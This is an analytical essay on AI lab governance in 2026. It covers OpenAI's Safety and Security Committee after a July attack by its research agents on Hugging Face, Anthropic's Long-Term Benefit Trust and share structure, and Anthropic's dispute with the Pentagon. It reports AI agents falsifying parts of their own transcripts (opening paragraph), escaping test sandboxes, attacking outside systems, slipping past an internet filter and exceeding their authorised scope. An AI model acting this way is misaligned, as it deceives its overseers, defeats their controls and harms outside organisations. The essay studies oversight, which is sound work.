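The agents also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. A director who asks for a test's transcript therefore cannot assume it is accurate, even if every employee is honest.

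The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their assignment did not cover OpenAI's response, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of who decided what.

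### What the committee has done

Soon after the restructuring, SSC chair Zico Kolter said the committee would deal with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, from catastrophic risks to effects on users' mental health (Fortune, 2025).

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee has used its powers. He said it had made two formal requests to delay a model, and had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. If he is right, the committee has some effective as well as formal control, at least when a delay is short enough for the company to accept. He did not give enough detail to show how much the delays cost or what worried the committee.

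Those delays concerned models on their way to release. The research model that led the July attack was never going to be released, so the committee might never have reviewed it for release, and the committee's power over internal testing is unclear.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) says that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review, but both happened after the attack. The leaders who handled the outage knew of an administrator-level compromise and could have reported it to the committee before the tests resumed, though they did not know about the message board.

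The remedy depends on the missing fact. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule about which incidents its staff must report to directors. If the committee knew and let the tests resume, better reporting would not have helped, and the Foundation should ask whether the members understood the danger or felt able to object.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the resources for its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the staff it has publicly named work mainly on grants and general operations. The agreement under which OpenAI supports the Foundation is not public, so OpenAI may have lent staff to the committee without announcing it.

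A small permanent staff could have helped the SSC. Even one investigator with access to every incident record might have recognised that the unauthorised internet access in May, the alert in June and the compromise in July were connected. A part-time director who receives a summary before each meeting would be much less likely to notice the connection. The investigator would still have needed others to record the incidents, and it is not clear that the team that saw the agent in May did so.

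### Oversight at the pace of the models

AI systems improve quickly enough that a committee can fall behind even if it does its work properly. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, where length means the time a skilled person would need for the same work. After *t* months, it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*t*/4)

If the committee met once a quarter, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between meetings. OpenAI went 17 months, from April 2025 to September 2026, without revising the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. At the same growth rate, if its best model could complete a one-hour task at the start of that period, its best model at the end could complete one of about 19 hours, or more than two working days.

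The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how much oversight it needs. A model can get better at long accounting jobs without becoming a better hacker, and a policy that sets limits on particular abilities does not go out of date just because models can handle longer tasks. Task length also describes what one system can do, while the agents in July became more dangerous by pooling the work of hundreds. It does not measure whether a model stays within its instructions or whether the company's safeguards have improved.

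Even a committee with an up-to-date policy could have met too seldom. Only 14 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the attack on 11 July. If quarterly meetings are 91 days apart, the chance of one falling in that period is 14 in 91, or about 15%. Counting from the events of 26 May, the chance rises to about 50%. The SSC could have held a special meeting, but only if someone had told it there was a reason to.

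The framework had problems unrelated to the speed of AI. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The lack of a revision does not prove that OpenAI broke this promise, since a review need not lead to changes. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that the text still did not mention the division between the nonprofit and the company, or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for "Critical" models before any model reached that level. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September without having added them, although it had announced in August that a revision was coming.

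Some critics think a model had reached the Critical level by July. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said a plain reading of the framework suggested that the attacking models qualified, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. If the models were Critical, the framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing them further.

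In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Each violation can cost the company up to $1 million in California. But as Not For Private Gain interprets the policy, it applies largely to models that OpenAI offers to outsiders, so it may do little about a research model used only inside the company. The Preparedness Framework does cover models used internally.

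### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is the best evidence in its favour. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it. OpenAI said the training pauses in August significantly set back its research.

OpenAI also now requires responders to pause an activity when a monitor raises a severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule makes it easier for a junior employee to pause a costly test, because she no longer has to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

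On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced its wider September pause. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

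These decisions must have been expensive for a company that plans to go public. Managers who cared only about growth would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning and some extra restrictions. The September incident suggests that the controls OpenAI added over the summer were not yet good enough, but stopping was the right response.

It is harder to say how much credit the SSC deserves. In its July and August accounts, OpenAI presents the pauses as the company's own decisions and describes the committee as receiving briefings and overseeing the review. Committee members may have privately insisted on a pause, or managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object. But managers could have made the same decisions without a committee, as they might after any public failure that worried customers and regulators.

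### Christiano joins the committee

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the SSC in September. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on human judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government role, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

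His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board, about seven weeks before the deadline in the restructuring agreements. It also gave the SSC someone else who could question OpenAI's researchers on technical details, which Kolter had previously been best placed to do.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stresses that these are personal judgments, not the output of a model. He fears that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could improve themselves very rapidly while developers still train them in ways that may reward seeking power. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

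OpenAI's willingness to appoint a critic counts in its favour. A company that wanted a docile committee would not have chosen a man who writes that most people could die if developers build superintelligence without better alignment. But he is one part-time director, and he told readers not to take his joining as an endorsement. He wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that very little of the SSC's work meets.

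### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They replied with an open letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and two other advisory bodies. According to Financial Express, they urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

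OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needs to keep its models open to monitoring.

The details that the researchers have given concern ordinary parts of their work:

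- Korbak had communicated with outside safety evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. He believed he was following the company's policies, which the letter describes as changing while the investigation went on.
- Balesni had been working on how to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The letter describes him as removing sensitive details before he shared material, keeping his managers informed, and having the support of some board members and executives.
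- Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive at once.

All three denied leaking information about new model designs that make the reasoning harder to monitor. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. A company that holds model weights and details of undisclosed software flaws needs secrecy rules and must sometimes dismiss people who break them, including people who care about safety.

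But the dismissals may weaken oversight even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who sees a strange message board may not mention it to an outside evaluator or a director if she doesn't know which conversations could get her fired. The SSC is especially vulnerable to employees keeping quiet because it seems to have few staff of its own, and the events of May and June show how easily a warning can stay within one team. Its members could help by reading the investigation file themselves and telling employees how to reach them.

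OpenAI has also moved specialists on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A good argument for the move is that engineers may never act on warnings from a central team. But a specialist may find it harder to contradict colleagues whose launch she is helping to prepare.

### California's lawsuit

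California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. He had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

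Bonta claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair and fraudulent business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

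He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also writes that, since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by its agents on code repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI had said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, though its review was unfinished.

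The opening pages of the complaint do not define a loss of control or give the period in which the 80 incidents happened. Some may have been serious break-ins, while others may have been an agent opening a web page it should not have reached. If most were minor, the number may partly reflect better monitoring. The number the SSC had heard about would still matter, because a committee that learns only of the worst cases cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

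Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards that followed the attack.

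The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes its own alert on 19 July and says it then contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. OpenAI's version is more detailed and fits with Hugging Face's confirmation on 20 July. But Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI's alert, so even OpenAI's version does little to improve its record of detection.

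Bonta has yet to prove the allegations in his complaint, but many of its central facts are undisputed, including the June advice and the absence of the monitors. A court would have to decide whether those failures were unlawful and whether OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

The complaint may prove more useful for the evidence it brings out. Bonta's introduction refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and doesn't describe what the Foundation's directors did. If the case goes forward, his lawyers could ask for the SSC's minutes and briefings, which might show what the committee knew in June. The complaint already quotes a warning from Christiano, a member of the SSC, about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and credits it to current and former OpenAI employees.

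### Similar incidents under other boards

Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not the only developer with this problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, according to Not For Private Gain. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, and a report of one at Meta followed on 5 August. Pusateri's remark about every major lab would also include Google DeepMind, although a lab can recognise the problem without having had an attack like this one.

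Agents got loose at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which choose their directors in very different ways. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, Anthropic has a trust, and Mark Zuckerberg has nearly complete control of Meta. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that agents got loose there.

The technical problem the companies share is a better explanation. They all test increasingly capable models, and they can measure dangerous abilities only by letting the models try to use them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve this. Choosing directors differently would not change that.

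Still, three companies are a small sample, and the public knows only about the incidents they found and disclosed. A company with a careful board might report more incidents than one with a careless board. Nobody has published how many tests each developer ran, so no one can compare their incident rates.

The incidents also differed in ways that matter for directors. At Anthropic and Meta, the models got out through configuration mistakes involving an outside supplier, without needing to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI's agents defeated the company's defences, cooperated on a large scale and learned some of the behaviour during training. OpenAI was also the only one of the three whose staff discovered the problem early, according to Not For Private Gain, but the company then failed to fix it properly.

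No board could be expected to notice a supplier's configuration mistake before a test began. But six weeks passed between the first sightings in May and the attack. If OpenAI's directors had known about the sightings, they could have used that time to require staff to report any escape from a sandbox to the SSC, and to bar them from restarting the tests until someone outside the testing team agreed. Any of these companies' boards could adopt such a rule, whoever appoints its directors.

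## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets five trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors. The trustees supervise the company without sitting on its board, whereas nine of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it controls. But Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a model's release themselves, and the founders and employees can apparently vote to overrule them.

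### How the trust chooses directors

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter at the close of a funding round to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock has no financial value and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The last step came in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check claims against documents such as Anthropic's charter.

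The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists who held them on 7 October. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. By elimination, it also elected Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest.

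The vacancy left the trust with half the votes instead of a majority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have decided an evenly split vote on releasing a model. He would probably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

The fourth seat may give the trust less power than the other three, even when it is filled. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates the seventh director, but that the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

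Suppose the trustees want to stop a release that the founders support. They persuade their own three directors to vote against it, but the three directors elected by stockholders vote to allow it, and the seventh director sides with the founders. The trustees cannot replace that director without the committee's agreement, so they lose four to three even though they nominally chose most of the board.

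This detail needs some caution because Head Topics used AI to compile its account from a CTV News story and rounds the founders' 50.1% of the votes to 51%. But Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for an exception.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Neither covers an ordinary release to customers. The notice gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, or to replace those directors, before a deal closes.

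### The trustees

Anthropic looks for trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Richard Fontaine is a national-security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, has worked in law and international affairs.

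Two early trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew more about AI safety. Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, left for a government post. Matheny, the head of RAND, left to avoid a possible conflict of interest. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the trust for replacing neither of them by the end of that May. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

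Trustees with legal or diplomatic experience can tell whether a company followed its own procedures, and they may be better than engineers at resisting political pressure. But if a model behaves strangely in a test, they need someone to explain how serious that is. If that person works for Anthropic, the trustees have the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023, who depended on the chief executive for their information.

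The method of appointment protects trustees from investors but also gives managers a say in choosing their own overseers. One-year terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop a colleague who has stopped doing the work, or one who asks awkward questions, because nobody has to dismiss her or give a public reason.

### The vote that can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The rule has changed several times. As Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reconstructs it, until November 2025 there were two ways to do this:

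- Holders of 75% of the voting power could agree to the change, leaving out the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares.
- Majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred stock could agree to it.

In November 2025, the first figure rose to 85%, and the second route began requiring 75% of the founders' voting common stock, possibly along with other votes.

Anthropic rewrote its charter in September 2026, before the company went public. As loops read it, the new charter no longer let stockholders override the trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. He concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in its trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus three weeks later, says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E stock, which votes only on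 limited matters, probably including overruling the trust.

The older thresholds still show how much depends on the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the holdings of the seven at the end of September, which add up to about 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion worth, or at least 2.4 billion shares between them, and in 2024 Anthropic said that neither owned voting shares. If that is still true, the founders' part of the voting shares is roughly:

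1.70 / (13.3 − 2.4) = 15.6%

Under an 85% rule, anyone with more than 15% can block a change. The founders would have had nearly a veto through their ordinary shares alone, although the stock options and rounding in these figures could put them slightly below 15%. Without their support, almost every other voting stockholder would have had to vote for a change, which is very unlikely at a company with millions of publicly held shares.

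The founders' new Class F share, with its 50.1% of general votes, makes them even more important. If Anthropic counted those votes under an 85% rule, the founders would need a fraction *x* of the remaining votes, where:

50.1 + 49.9*x* = 85

This gives *x* ≈ 0.70, so the founders would need the holders of about 70% of the other votes to pass a change with them. The other stockholders could not pass one without the founders, even if they all voted together.

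The second route would have required six of the seven founders to agree. Each owns about a seventh of their combined shares, so any five have less than 72%, short of the 75% needed. By contrast, any four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. An eighth early employee, Benjamin Mann, is often called a co-founder but has no part in the Class F vote. If the old charter counted him as a founder, the ownership percentages above would be different.

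Outside investors therefore have little chance of removing the trust against the founders' wishes. The trust is much weaker when the founders and staff unite against it. A similar alliance of executives and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, even though they had no legal right to overrule it. Anthropic seems to have given its founders and staff a legal way to overrule the trust.

### Is the override a weakness?

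*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Trustees who know that stockholders can abolish their powers may give in before anyone calls a vote. The essay also objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not judge how likely such a vote was.

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and the override a failsafe. It said the thresholds would rise over time because it would need to revise the trust less as it gained experience with it, while the stakes of a change would grow. That is a reasonable way to treat a new kind of institution. Five people who choose their own successors could become negligent or fall under someone's influence, and if nobody could correct them, Anthropic would have shifted the danger of recklessness from a chief executive to the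 trustees.

A formal vote is also better than a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where staff forced out their board over a weekend without seeing its evidence. A vote at least requires a proposal and a count, and it might give the trustees time to explain themselves.

But the argument for a failsafe does not justify giving the founders and staff control of it. They manage the company, own much of its stock, and are the people the trustees are most likely to oppose. Anthropic could have required a court to approve any change, or a public official to review it. Either would have protected the company from bad trustees without letting the founders and staff remove the trustees who oversee them.

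The secrecy is harder to defend than the rule. loops notes that besides the trust agreement, there is an unpublished voting agreement that might oblige the trust to elect directors in certain ways. He thought Anthropic might publish both as part of the listing. Trustees who want the public to rely on them have a strong reason to show what they have agreed to.

### What the trust has done

The trust has used its main power, which is to appoint directors. Its appointees include Narasimhan, who heads a large drug company; Liddell, a former White House official; and a founder of a media company. None of the three is known for technical work on AI safety. But according to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which gives them a formal way to question the company's safety decisions.

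There is no public evidence that the trust has ever opposed Anthropic's management. The trustees may never have done so, but private disagreement would be hard to see from outside. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays only because the committee's chair testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. No trustee or director of Anthropic has had to testify about the trust in a similar case.

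The empty seat is clearer evidence against the trust. Its influence depends on electing four of the seven directors, but it had only three in place for at least four months, while Anthropic prepared for the largest share sale in history and dealt with break-ins by its models during testing. The trustees may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, or negotiating over one. Even so, if they were worried about the trust's control of the board, they had good reason to hurry.

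Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told CTV News that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Anthropic faced such a decision in February 2026.

### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next model, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

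A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while an equally capable but less careful rival continued, the world would get the same dangerous model a little later, from a worse developer. Anthropic would also lose some of the money and influence it hopes to use to improve the industry's standards. Under the old pledge, managers might even have been tempted to declare weak safeguards adequate, because admitting they were inadequate would have obliged them to stop.

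However, the new rule does not require Anthropic to pause when developers are close together, which is when they are most tempted to take risks and the old rule was most needed. If every developer adopted the new rule, three companies with equally good models could each continue because the other two had not stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that rivalry would make private companies behave this way. Anthropic's decision supports his premise more strongly than similar conduct by a less cautious developer would, because its founders had built the company around safety.

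Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but gave the trustees no veto. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic seems to have published what the trustees advised. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, was on the board at the time. If the trustees objected strongly, they could have tried to replace directors who supported the change, but there is no sign that they did. They may have agreed with it, since a trustee can believe in the mission and still think that pausing alone would achieve little.

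Anthropic's later statements about slowing AI development seem to conflict. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside it, but that slowing frontier development has to be an industry-wide effort. On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

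Taken literally, Amodei's promise restores most of the pledge that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. But it includes no definition of safety, no test and no indication of who decides. A director who wanted to delay a model could quote it in a board meeting, and it might influence other directors because the chief executive wrote it. The trustees could not enforce it, and a court would probably treat it as a general assurance.

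### Anthropic's own pauses

Anthropic suspended some of its work in 2026, though no pledge required it to. After it disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, it halted cyber evaluations by outside groups. It also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company described both measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

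These pauses show that Anthropic's managers will accept some delay when they see a concrete danger. But stopping particular tests and training tasks costs much less than stopping the development of a model, and a company whose models have just attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to be careful. OpenAI, which had a different kind of board, also paused work after its own incident. The trust's part in Anthropic's decision is unknown, and managers would probably have made the same choice without it.

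### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had increased its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above its announced range. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

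The new stockholders gain very little power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. These Class A shares carry one vote each, and their holders cannot outvote the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relays a warning in the prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders. Selling more shares will not dilute the voting rights of the trust or the founders.

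On paper, the listing strengthened the founders more than it weakened the trust. Before the listing, Razavi held her seat through a vote of preferred investors. Now the founders can decide the election for every seat the trust doesn't fill. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee, where she can influence who sits on the board.

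The balance of power should shift as the founders leave. KSL reports that once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile investor would then need several elections to replace the whole board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he expects the founders to run it for an indefinite period first. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, the founders will probably still be in charge when the most important decisions are made.

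Public trading may affect the trust more through employees than through stockholders' votes. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders must wait up to a year. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Suppose an engineer owned 100,000 shares and sold 10,000. At the opening price of $111.50, her other 90,000 were worth about $10 million. If a model delay then lowered the price by 5%, she would lose about $500,000 on shares she could not yet sell. Even if she believes in the mission, she may find it hard to think clearly about the delay, and she may also have a vote on whether to overrule the trustees.

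The founders have more at stake, since each holds shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The pledges reduce how much the founders would personally gain from a risky release. But a founder who plans to give $16 billion to good causes may see a falling share price as a loss to those causes, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors might.

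Money from the listing makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The offering added about $79.4 billion, and the private sale brought the total to about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months. The board could therefore hold back a model for several months without running out of cash. A pause of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion in total, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

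### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Both companies put a body with a public mission above their directors. The table compares what the two bodies can do.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Trustees have no financial stake and elect their successors | Nine of eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| Information | Advance notice of certain major actions | Most directors attend the company's board meetings, and the SSC's chair receives the same information |
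| Power to stop a release | None, except through the directors it elects | The SSC can require a halt |
| Resistance to amendment | Founders and employees can apparently overrule the trustees | Stockholders cannot remove its rights, but its own board can give them up after notice to California |

Anthropic's trustees are clearly more independent than OpenAI's directors. A trustee who favours a delay loses no money and does not serve on the board with the company's managers. Some of this advantage is lost at board level, because the directors the trust elects must weigh stockholders' financial interests even when deciding whether a model is safe. OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests in safety decisions, although they have more personal and institutional reasons to consider them.

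The trustees' distance from the company leaves them less informed about it. OpenAI's shared directors routinely see budgets and launch plans, while Anthropic's trustees have to rely on formal notices and on what their directors choose to tell them. Neither arrangement guarantees that bad news reaches the top, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed.

OpenAI has the better rule for emergencies. Its committee can order a halt without the agreement of the rest of the board. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade at least four of the seven directors. If they failed, they could replace some of the directors they appointed and ask again, but by then customers might already have the model.

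OpenAI's structure is also harder for insiders to undo than Anthropic's. The Foundation's board could surrender its special shares, but it would probably first have to give California's attorney general notice and time to go to court. No public official is known to have a similar right to advance notice if Anthropic's founders and employees decide to overrule the trust.

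## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

Anthropic designed its trust to protect the company's mission from shareholders, but in February 2026 the pressure came from the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department barred Claude from its supply chain. A federal judge in California has since struck down the broadest measures against the company, while an appeals court in Washington has upheld a narrower ban on using Claude in the department's work.

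### The two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

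Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed more than its commercial policy did, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human involvement.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once it delivers a model to the department's systems, it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an officer had violated a limit, the company might never have found out.

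In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

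The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have had little practical effect on the department. But it objected to a company setting them at all. On 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

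### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

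Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban and that it would challenge any designation in court.

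Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own contract. The July contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about what would happen to them if they kept using Claude.

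Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable Claude during a military operation. It is hard to believe he thought this if he was still trying to buy Claude.

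### What the government can compel

The government has several legal levers over a developer. The table compares the ones that Hegseth used or threatened to use.

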